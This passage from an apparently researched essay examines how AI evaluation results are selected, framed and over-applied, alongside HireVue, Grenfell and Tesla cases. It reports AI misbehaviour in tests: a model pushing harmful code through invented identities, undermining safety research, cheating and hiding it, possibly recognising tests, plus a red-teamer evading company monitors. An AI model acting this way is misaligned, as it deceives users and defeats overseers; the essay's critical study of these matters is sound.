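When a press release exaggerated, the odds that the news did too were 6.5 times higher for advice, 20 times higher for causal claims and 56 times higher for conclusions about humans. The study is observational, so some papers may have led both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But other research also suggests that press releases are the main source of science news, and Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally approve the releases. Journalists did add exaggeration in up to 18% of stories based on releases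 that did not exaggerate.

Few press releases in the study included caveats, but when one did, the news was more likely to include one too. Among press releases that made causal claims, 69% of those with a caveat led to at least one news story, compared with 51% of those without. Because so few releases had caveats, the difference could be as small as zero, and press officers may have felt free to add them only where they already expected coverage. Still, the result does not support the fear that caveats put journalists off. The findings also suggest that a disclaimer is more likely to reach the public from an announcement than from a technical report, since journalists copy the announcement.

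### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

Experts also drop qualifications when they repeat a result, and the damage can build up over many years. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through 242 papers linked by 675 citations. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them.

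Four of the most influential papers reported data in favour of the claim, and all four came from one laboratory. Six other papers, which nobody refuted, had data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the rest, though a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten studies.

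Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through their references, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. None of the reviews contained new data on the claim. Qualifications also disappeared when one paper cited another. One paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations that supported this idea about timing, nine led to papers that did not mention it. Another study had found the protein in only a few fibres of two of five patients, and three papers cited it as confirmation.

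Greenberg chose a claim that was already widely believed, so this network provides little evidence of how common such distortion is. Broader checks suggest that most citations are sound. *MyCites*, a proposal for reporting inaccurate citations, describes a study of 306 citations in ecology, of which 7.2% did not support the claim in any way and another 11.1% were open to other interpretations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* says the harm from such errors is hard to judge because it depends on how much the misquoted source matters to the paper's argument. But the problem extends beyond one disease. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in the literature on a type of lung surgery, where a paper that questioned the operation received only two citations from the group of studies examined.

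AI evaluations have much shorter chains of repetition than this, and no one has mapped them in a comparable way. The mechanism still applies because it doesn't require bad faith. Raconteur and the AI Agent Index both omit the institutes' disclaimer, so someone who cites either one can restore it only by going back to the original report.

### Warnings that readers see

Qualifications can also fail to influence people who have read them. Psychologists have studied one version of this, the sleeper effect, since the Second World War, when researchers found that an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that a discounting cue, which is a reason to distrust a message, such as an unreliable source, initially makes the message less persuasive. Later, people still remember the message but its link to the cue weakens,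 so they become more persuaded than they were at first. In early experiments, participants could often still name the untrustworthy source when asked, but they had stopped connecting it with the message.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and reported a long series of experiments in which it appeared mostly when the cue came after the message. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available studies and found delayed persuasion only when the message and the cue both made a strong first impression. The effect was larger when the cue came last and when people were able and motivated to think about the message, so expert readers are not obviously safer.

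In the Sonnet case, the technical report's disclaimer comes before the results, where a sleeper effect is less likely. The web page's main warning, that the findings are preliminary, comes in the conclusion. By the psychologists' account, a sleeper effect is more likely there, but "preliminary" is probably too mild to make readers discount the findings at first, so there is little doubt to fade later. The sleeper effect may explain why some people misremember a result they once read carefully, but it cannot explain the errors of people who never saw the warning.

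Disclaimers on dietary supplements are a simpler test, because they are printed on the product and nobody has to pass them on. Since 1994, American law has required makers of certain health claims to add that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not evaluated the statement. The notice must be prominent and in bold, according to the FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025). Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a review of 11 studies of consumers' responses. People mostly failed to notice the disclaimer or said it did not change their view, and in randomised comparisons it made little difference to how they saw the product. Many still believed the FDA had evaluated the product after reading that it had not. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement users and 45% of non-users wrongly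 thought a government agency had to approve products such as weight-loss supplements as effective before sale.

The trade publication MM+M, reporting on the same review, adds that many consumers dismissed the notice as legal protection for the seller, while actual FDA approval made a product seem safer. Looking at advertising in general, Green and Armstrong (2012) found no evidence that mandatory disclaimers benefit consumers, and they argue in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* that such warnings often backfire.

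These results probably overstate the problem for professional readers, since an official deciding whether to use an AI system has more reason to read carefully than a shopper choosing vitamins. But they fit the stock sentence about commercial products in the institutes' disclaimer well, because regular readers of NIST reports have probably learned to skip it.

### Summaries written by AI

Many people now read long reports through an AI summary, which adds another retelling. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a result. It can drop a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general. It can change the past tense to the present, which extends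 a finding beyond the people studied. It can also turn a description into a recommendation.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, the number rose to 65, and when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies, it rose to 80. This instruction made broad conclusions more likely across the models tested with it. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries of the same articles by medical experts.

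The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles, so short summaries can preserve the scope of a finding. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts either, although the estimate for the newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leaned towards broader claims. Peters and Chin-Yee measured wording, not whether the broader claims were justified, so a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counts as an overgeneralisation even if the evidence supports it.

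All ten models are now old, but work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that AI agents writing reports from sources frequently produce oversimplified conclusions unsupported by the cited evidence. The agents often had not read their sources closely enough. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate the strength of claims in different parts of papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in discussion sections, so a model with access only to abstracts starts from an overconfident version. Likewise, a chatbot that found only the institutes' web page on Sonnet would miss the sentence about release.

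*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) comes closest to testing how models report on AI research. The researchers took 40 questions from papers newly accepted at a language-model conference and gave 22 models abstracts of related work. The models overstated how fully the earlier papers had dealt with the questions, but recognised most of these errors when they checked the papers separately. More capable models judged the papers more accurately, but had a larger gap between what they could recognise and what they reported. Better understanding therefore does not guarantee a better summary, although a separate checking step might help.

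Models may also add qualifications of their own. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses a coding scheme that separates limits found in the source from doubts with no basis in it, and checks whether the source contains a claim that the model describes as not shown. A reader of an AI summary that says a test "does not establish safety" would have to open the report to learn whether the evaluator wrote that.

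## How developers select and present outside test results

Journalists and chatbots can repeat only the results that reach the public, and the developer has a lot of influence over which ones do. It usually chooses who tests a model before release, which version they get, how long they have it, and what they must keep confidential. It often also approves what they publish.

### The terms of access

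The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms that eight developers set for outside testers of their 2025 models, relying largely on the companies' published documents and survey answers. It found no mention of outside tests in the material from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and the terms set by the other five had little in common.

| Developer and model | Testers named | Longest access | Who controls publication |
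|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Not given | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations | Two to three weeks | OpenAI for tests before release, testers for tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Three to five weeks | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | None | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review or possible redaction |
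| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government-linked academy | Not given | Testers, once the model is out |

A developer can be generous on one term and restrictive on another. xAI reported the longest access but did not say who had it. Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time and lets them choose their own methods, but it does not name them, and its own experts rate how harmful the model's outputs were and write the reports. OpenAI named the most testers and shows them its summaries of their work before release so that they can correct factual errors, but it makes the final decision on what goes into a system card.

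The companies' written promises are just as uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored how firmly developers commit to sharing their evaluation results. Anthropic got 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each, Google DeepMind 43%, and the lowest scorer 0%. Google DeepMind's policy mentions only "aiming" to inform governments when a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses a material risk to public safety, and it includes no promise to publish results.

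Confidentiality also limits who could notice an omission. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the nonprofit gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. These are sensible ways to protect a developer's secrets, but they mean that very few people, even at METR, know what a published report leaves out.

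METR has disclosed what some of these reviews removed. After its 2025 report on GPT-5, a staff member, Lucas Sato, listed the redactions in an online comment: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR describes an "informal understanding" that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff would check the text for confidential material but not judge its conclusions about risk. The public has only METR's word that OpenAI kept to this and did not use its contractual right to block some of those conclusions.

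METR needs no agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download. It labels each evaluation report "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The three reports without company involvement all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership.

A developer may also be able to drop out of an outside testing exercise. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in early 2026, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use them. A list of participants in such an exercise shows who finished it. If the rules let a company leave quietly, readers cannot distinguish a company that left after bad news from one that never joined.

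### Publishing one pass out of four

Bayes' rule shows how much damage this kind of selection can do. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious flaw. A flawed model passes any one outside test with probability 0.5, and a sound model passes with probability 0.95. If a developer commissions one test and would publish the result whatever it was, a pass lowers the probability of a flaw to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

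Now suppose that the developer commissions four independent tests and publishes a single pass if it gets one. A flawed model fails all four only one time in sixteen, so it produces a publishable pass with probability 0.94. A sound model almost always produces one. The probability of a flaw after the published pass is

0.2 × 0.94 / (0.2 × 0.94 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 19%

The developer has learned a great deal because it knows how many of the four tests the model passed. Without that number, readers learn almost nothing from the published result, even if it is true.

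| Tests passed, out of four | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 1 | 99% |

In all four cases the developer can publish the same result. With three passes and one failure, a flaw is more likely than it was before any testing, because sound models rarely fail. A reader who thinks it equally likely that the developer ran one test or picked from four should put the chance of a flaw at about 16%, so even an honest developer with one pass gets only about half the credit it deserves.

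Readers can learn something from silence if they know a test took place. If outsiders know that a developer commissioned one test and it publishes nothing, the probability of a flaw rises to 71%. But if half of all developers commission no test, for reasons unrelated to flaws, and outsiders can't tell which ones they are, silence raises the probability only to 26%. It therefore matters whether a company can withdraw from a test unseen, because silence counts against a developer much less when nobody knows that testing began.

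The calculation assumes that the four tests miss flaws independently. If they share a blind spot, each extra test adds less to a flawed model's chance of a lucky pass, so hiding the failures misleads readers less. Fixing a flaw after a failed test and then passing a new one is different from hiding a failure, because the new result describes a changed model. That result is still weaker evidence if the developer fixed only what the testers happened to find. A long list of testers does not imply that a developer is shopping for a pass. OpenAI's nine for GPT-5 mostly examined different things, including biological risk, hacking and deception. Outsiders cannot see whether any leading developer hides failed tests. A developer could achieve much the same effect more cheaply by hiring a tester who is unlikely to find anything, much as bond issuers have shopped among credit rating agencies.

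### The model that UK AISI did not test

When a developer leaves out an outside tester, the reason can be unclear even after the omission becomes public. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, to a limited group of approved American organisations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI before release, though comparable American organisations had access. Anthropic did not explain why UK AISI was left out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

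The timing invited suspicion. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI had published an unflattering report on the previous model, Mythos 5, only weeks earlier. The institute's researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards.

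Later reporting supports a different explanation. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a September 24 Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to models launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, also attributes the restriction on Mythos 5.1 to the White House.

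In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a British government spokesperson says that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits less neatly with government pressure as the explanation. Either the American policy was not uniform, or it allowed sharing once American tests were complete. Government pressure is still better supported, but without Anthropic's account nobody can rule out that the company also preferred to avoid a critical tester.

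The White House reversed its position in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), access had been interrupted for 17 days. They note that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only legislation could give it that power.

Other outsiders did test the new models. METR lists a partnership evaluation of Opus 5.5 dated September 22, and in the system card for Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's testing was "consistent with" its own assessment. But UK AISI had itself seen the earlier model misbehave. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. An outside check before release would have been valuable because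 the company was reporting an improvement.

The two organisations have since disagreed about what such improvements mean. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they differ over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Improved training would be reassuring, but if the models recognised the test, it has become less able to detect bad behaviour. A reader who sees only one organisation's account may never learn of the other explanation.

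American review would not necessarily give the public the missing information. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and right had written to ask for it.

### Why evaluators accept the terms

Developers have good reasons to set conditions for outside testers. A tester may see an unreleased model, its raw reasoning and records of internal incidents, and developers would share less if they could not keep these confidential. METR itself calls it "very reasonable" for developers to review reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property.

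Voluntary access has also produced findings that a company might have preferred to keep private. During the pilot, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR published this result, noting that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR could not have run the exercise from outside the company. Access before release can improve the product as well. Ticong reports that earlier government testing, which included non-public configurations and early safeguards, led Anthropic to change its defences.

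Testing without the developer's help can also cause problems. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside evaluators tested Fable 5, safeguards refused some prompts or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each evaluator had to decide whether to count these cases as failures, so their scores did not all measure the same thing. They could not test Mythos 5 at all because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

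These arguments justify keeping secrets out of a report, but not giving the developer a veto over its conclusions. A contract could let a developer remove technical details while leaving the evaluator free to state its overall judgement of risk. METR's informal understanding with OpenAI worked roughly this way, although its contract did not.

### What goes in the headline

A developer can publish an unfavourable result and still make it easy to miss. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, it announced that its automated assessment had found a "low" level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The system card also included UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks.

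Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, reviewed the card in their 2026 *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They explained that compromising safety research means actively working against attempts to test the model's behaviour. They also found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic had disclosed all of this, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", which the reviewers considered the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

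The headline and the regression can both be accurate, because Anthropic's assessment combined many kinds of behaviour and UK AISI's figure concerned only one. A sevenfold increase could also mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%. But the announcement leads with the overall level, and someone who wants to use the model for safety research needs the institute's figure much more.

Simula compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the pattern "frontier-wide". Its researchers assessed the documents but did not test the models. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than the other two companies about contamination (when a model has seen test questions during training) and about how its models compare with competitors. But they criticised it for no longer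 disclosing some contamination details, and for adding a safeguard that lowers performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objected that Anthropic had "buried" the disclosure of this safeguard in the card, even though it affected only 0.03% of queries.

Many developers disclose far less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety evaluations of the five it compared, including red-teaming by several outside organisations, and that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card gave the most detailed account of the system as a whole. The card for xAI's Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks. Of 100 model cards, more than 90% covered the technical categories, but many of the safety-critical categories appeared in fewer than half. Critics can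 find a regression in a long card and complain about where the developer put it, but they can't do this when a card omits the subject. Criticism of framing therefore tends to fall on the companies that disclose the most.

Some unfavourable findings do appear prominently. In the summary of its report on Sol, which OpenAI approved, METR states that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The bluntest example is METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR wrote in the review's summary that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey was too small and coarse to be much evidence of overall risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that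 AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR wrote the review itself, so it could put its main criticism where readers would see it.

### HireVue's audit

An older case, involving HireVue, which sells software that scores job applicants, shows both selective scope and favourable framing. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. The following year HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on harmful algorithms. ORCAA's report and HireVue's announcement are both public.

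ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one HireVue product, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The assessments scored recorded video answers and games on qualities such as communication and adaptability. In this use, the software ranked the candidates. The highest-ranked went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine the assessments that HireVue builds for individual clients. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. A match would not show that high scorers do well in the job.

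ORCAA describes its method as "an extended conversation". It interviewed HireVue staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then worked with HireVue to rank their concerns and plan responses. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

According to the report, HireVue also had not yet studied how regional accents affected scores, and its data suggested that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment midway. About 5% of videos went to a human because they contained too little to score, and this rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then had the algorithm score these answers. This closed the gap in how often candidates were sent to a human, but does not by itself show that their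 scores were fair.

ORCAA stated that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because such cases teach more. It had also accepted, without checking, HireVue's assurances about which improvements were complete.

HireVue (2021) announced the results on January 12, 2021. It quoted the "work as advertised" conclusion and correctly said that the audit covered an assessment for early-career candidates. But it called this "a representative use case", almost the opposite of what ORCAA had written, and did not mention the unchecked assurances or the open problems. In the same announcement, HireVue said it had removed visual analysis, which scored candidates partly on their facial movements, from all new assessments. HireVue presented this as a separate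 decision based on its own research, while EPIC (2021) pointed to its own complaint and the public outcry. ORCAA's report shows that the phase-out began before the audit and that some older assessments still used visual data.

Critics noticed the gap between the audit and HireVue's announcement of it. A commentary reposted by Low (2021) argued that HireVue seemed more interested in favourable press than in examining itself. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are "simply good PR". Neither criticism shows that the software was biased, but the documents do show that HireVue used a limited audit to suggest more than the auditor had endorsed.

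A Fortune article, quoted in ORCAA's *Fortune* post, called HireVue's decision to commission an audit an example for other businesses to follow. ORCAA similarly noted that most companies never have their algorithms independently audited and that nobody had required HireVue to do so. HireVue also offered the full report on its website, where readers could find the auditor's warning about representativeness on the first two pages, whereas readers of a system card often get only the developer's summary of an outside tester's findings.

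## Results applied to versions and products that were not tested

By describing one use of its software as representative, HireVue invited buyers to apply ORCAA's findings to assessments that ORCAA had never examined. Laboratories that test physical products have formal rules against applying results to items they didn't test. Those rules don't cover most AI evaluation, and they have sometimes failed even where they applied.

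### What a laboratory may claim

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires every test report to state that its results relate only to the items tested. In *Question on Reporting*, European Accreditation, which represents Europe's accreditation bodies, considers a laboratory that left this statement out because its report already gave the product's serial number. It answers that the omission breaks the rule and that the customer cannot waive the statement, even in writing. Without the statement, later readers might mistake the report for approval of a whole batch or for product certification.

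The protection against selective quotation is weaker. PJLabs' *Reporting Results* (2024), a presentation from an accreditation body, reproduces a note in the standard about a statement forbidding anyone to copy a report, except in full, without the laboratory's approval. The statement helps to stop people taking parts of the report out of context. But a note is not a requirement, and NIST (2018) lists the statement only as a recommendation in its summary of the standard.

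NIST also runs NVLAP, an American programme that accredits laboratories. The programme's handbook (NIST, 2020) requires any test report that carries the NVLAP name or symbol to include a warning that the client must not use the report to claim "product certification, approval, or endorsement" by NVLAP, NIST or any other US government agency. Laboratories may call themselves "accredited" but not "certified", because NVLAP has checked their competence, not their customers' products. They also may not report data from another product without indicating where the data came from.

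To state that a product meets a specification, a laboratory needs a decision rule, agreed with the customer, for turning a measurement into a verdict. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the British accreditation body, uses the example of a vehicle that must weigh no more than 2,200 kg. Suppose a laboratory measures 2,150 kg, with an uncertainty of 100 kg. One rule accepts any reading below the limit as long as the uncertainty is no more than 100 kg, so the vehicle passes. A stricter rule subtracts the uncertainty from the limit, so the reading would have to be 2,100 kg or less, and the vehicle fails. UKAS calls a verdict that takes no account of uncertainty "worthless". If the customer does not ask for a verdict, the laboratory should not give one, and the customer decides whether the result is good enough.

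Applying a limit to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours with an interval from 5 to 40, would require the same choice. If the limit were 20 hours, Sol would pass under a rule that used the central estimate but fail under one that required the whole interval to lie below the limit. Without an agreed rule, readers apply their own, usually without noticing.

### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the building with plastic foam insulation beneath aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. In its September 2024 Phase 2 report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products. Much of this dishonesty involved applying test results to untested walls.

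English guidance at the time allowed combustible insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall if the complete wall met set criteria in a fire test called BS 8414. A laboratory builds a full-scale wall, including its cladding, insulation and fire barriers, and lights a fire at the base. The result applies only to that combination, so an insulation board cannot pass BS 8414 by itself.

Kingspan's K15 foam had a successful test in 2005, in a wall faced with cement-based boards. According to the Inquiry, Kingspan then sold K15 for years as suitable for tall buildings in general, whatever else was in the wall, knowing this was false. It also changed the foam in 2006, so the K15 on sale was no longer the product that had been tested. Walls containing the new foam performed disastrously in tests in 2007 and 2008, but Kingspan kept selling it. In 2009 the company obtained a certificate from LABC,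 the body that represents council building inspectors. The certificate contained false statements about K15 and supported its use on tall buildings generally. Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 test report until October 2020.

Celotex wanted to compete with K15. A wall containing its foam failed the test in early 2014. For a second test that May, the company added fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, issued a report that did not mention the boards, and the Inquiry found that the Establishment had been complicit. Celotex sold the foam under a new name, RS5000, as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height".

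Celotex's product literature did state that the fire classification applied only to the listed components and that the building's designer would have to consider any changes. But the list left out the magnesium oxide boards, so even a designer who followed it exactly would have built a different wall from the one that passed.

Arconic made the aluminium panels, Reynobond 55 PE. Installers could rivet them flat or hang them as folded trays called cassettes, and the cassettes did far worse in Arconic's own fire tests. A 2008 British product certificate gave the panels a favourable fire rating without distinguishing between the two forms. The Inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from the market.

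| Product | What the laboratory tested | What went on the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Kingspan K15 | An earlier foam, behind cement-based boards | A later foam, behind polyethylene-core panels |
| Celotex RS5000 | Foam with added magnesium oxide boards, behind cement-based panels | Foam without those boards, behind polyethylene-core panels |
| Reynobond 55 PE | Riveted panels and cassettes, with much worse results for cassettes | Cassettes |

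Most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower was RS5000, with a smaller amount of K15, and nobody had tested the complete wall. Celotex presented RS5000 to Harley, the cladding contractor, as suitable for the tower although it knew it was not. In the Inquiry's view, Harley paid too little attention to fire safety because it assumed that others, and ultimately building control, would make sure the design was safe. The architects, Studio E, did not recognise that the panels were dangerous. The council's building control department did not properly examine the design or the choice of materials. Each of them could have asked for a test of the whole wall, but the documents about individual products made it easier not to ask for one.

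In its first report, in 2019, the Inquiry identified the polyethylene-core panels as the principal reason the fire spread as it did, so the mismatched insulation tests were not the main cause of the disaster. Kingspan has acknowledged serious past failings but says they did not cause the fire, and Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product.

### Tesla's injury claim

A maker can also read too much into accurate data about a product that an agency did test. Tesla's Model 3 earned five stars in every category from NHTSA, the American road safety agency. Tesla then combined the agency's figures for frontal, side and rollover crashes into one overall risk, compared it with the figures for other cars, and announced in October 2018 that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested.

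NHTSA responded that it does not distinguish between cars beyond the five-star rating, so there is no "safest" car among those that earn it. Ten days after Tesla's announcement, the agency's chief counsel sent the company a letter calling the claims misleading and telling it to stop making them. NHTSA also referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission.

The agency's main objection was about weight. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier, which imitates a collision with a vehicle of similar weight, so NHTSA considers results comparable only between vehicles within about 250 pounds of each other. The test does not measure the effect of colliding with a much heavier vehicle, which is generally worse for people in the lighter one. Tesla replied that its statements were accurate and based on NHTSA's own data. Its arithmetic may well have been right, but the tests could not support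 a ranking of every car on the road.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI models change often, whereas a foam board stays much the same once a builder fixes it to a wall. The British construction industry also had an agreed test and pass mark for the whole wall, and no comparable standard exists for AI models. Deliberate deception played a large part at Grenfell, while in the AI cases developers and evaluators have usually disclosed the mismatch somewhere, even if few people noticed.

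A laboratory that tests one board can't assume the next board from the factory is the same, which is a large part of why ISO/IEC 17025 limits results to the items tested. AI evaluators don't have this problem, because copies of a model are identical and a result for one copy holds for every copy running with the same settings. But developers and customers keep changing the version, the settings and the software around the model, and the result may not hold after those changes.

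### Versions, tools and updates

The model that evaluators test before release may differ from the one customers get, as US AISI and UK AISI warned in their disclaimer on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their report also shows that an AI model can be hard to identify. It gives the release date as October 22, 2024 in the introduction and as October 10 in the description of the tested models. Anthropic had also used the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" for a different model that June, so the institutes had to label the two "old" and "new". A buyer who reads only that governments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet cannot tell which model the result covers. UK AISI distinguished the tested model from the released one more clearly in its November 2025 alignment tests, where it described one model as a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5.

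When Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised the model's high position on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and said so in its announcement. The site later added the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd.

Most people also use a product built around a model, which is often not what evaluators test. For the Sonnet tests, the institutes put the model inside agents they designed. Depending on the task, these agents could use a command line, run Python programs, edit files or take compiled software apart. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on the same model will give it different instructions, documents and filters, any of which could make it safer or less safe than it was in the tests.

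New tools can make a result out of date even if the model stays the same. On the day Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, it also launched computer use, which lets the model operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. The institutes' list of tools includes nothing like it, yet a reader of The Digital Insider's story about "rigorous safety evaluations" would reasonably think that the government tests covered it. Tools made a big difference in the institutes' own biology results. A model that passes a test because it lacks some ability may no longer pass once it has a tool that supplies that ability.

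Developers can also update a model already in use without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days, although its own tests had looked good. Outside evaluations of GPT-4o from the previous year could not have covered the change, even though the name was the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less willing to follow a prompt to reason step by step. Business customers can often choose a dated version and stay on it for a while, but people using a chatbot's website usually get whatever version the developer is currently running.

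Most updates leave most behaviour alone, so a test result can still be useful after an update. How useful it is depends on how likely the change was to introduce the flaw. In the earlier example, a clean result from a strong test lowered the probability of a serious flaw from 20% to 2.4%. If an update then has a one in ten chance of introducing the flaw, the probability rises to about 12%. Most of the reassurance from the test is gone, but the reader still knows more than someone who has seen no test.

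### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Released models often come with classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Cybersecurity evaluators usually switch these off to learn what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. Anthropic calls this practice standard in its account of four other incidents during cyber tests.

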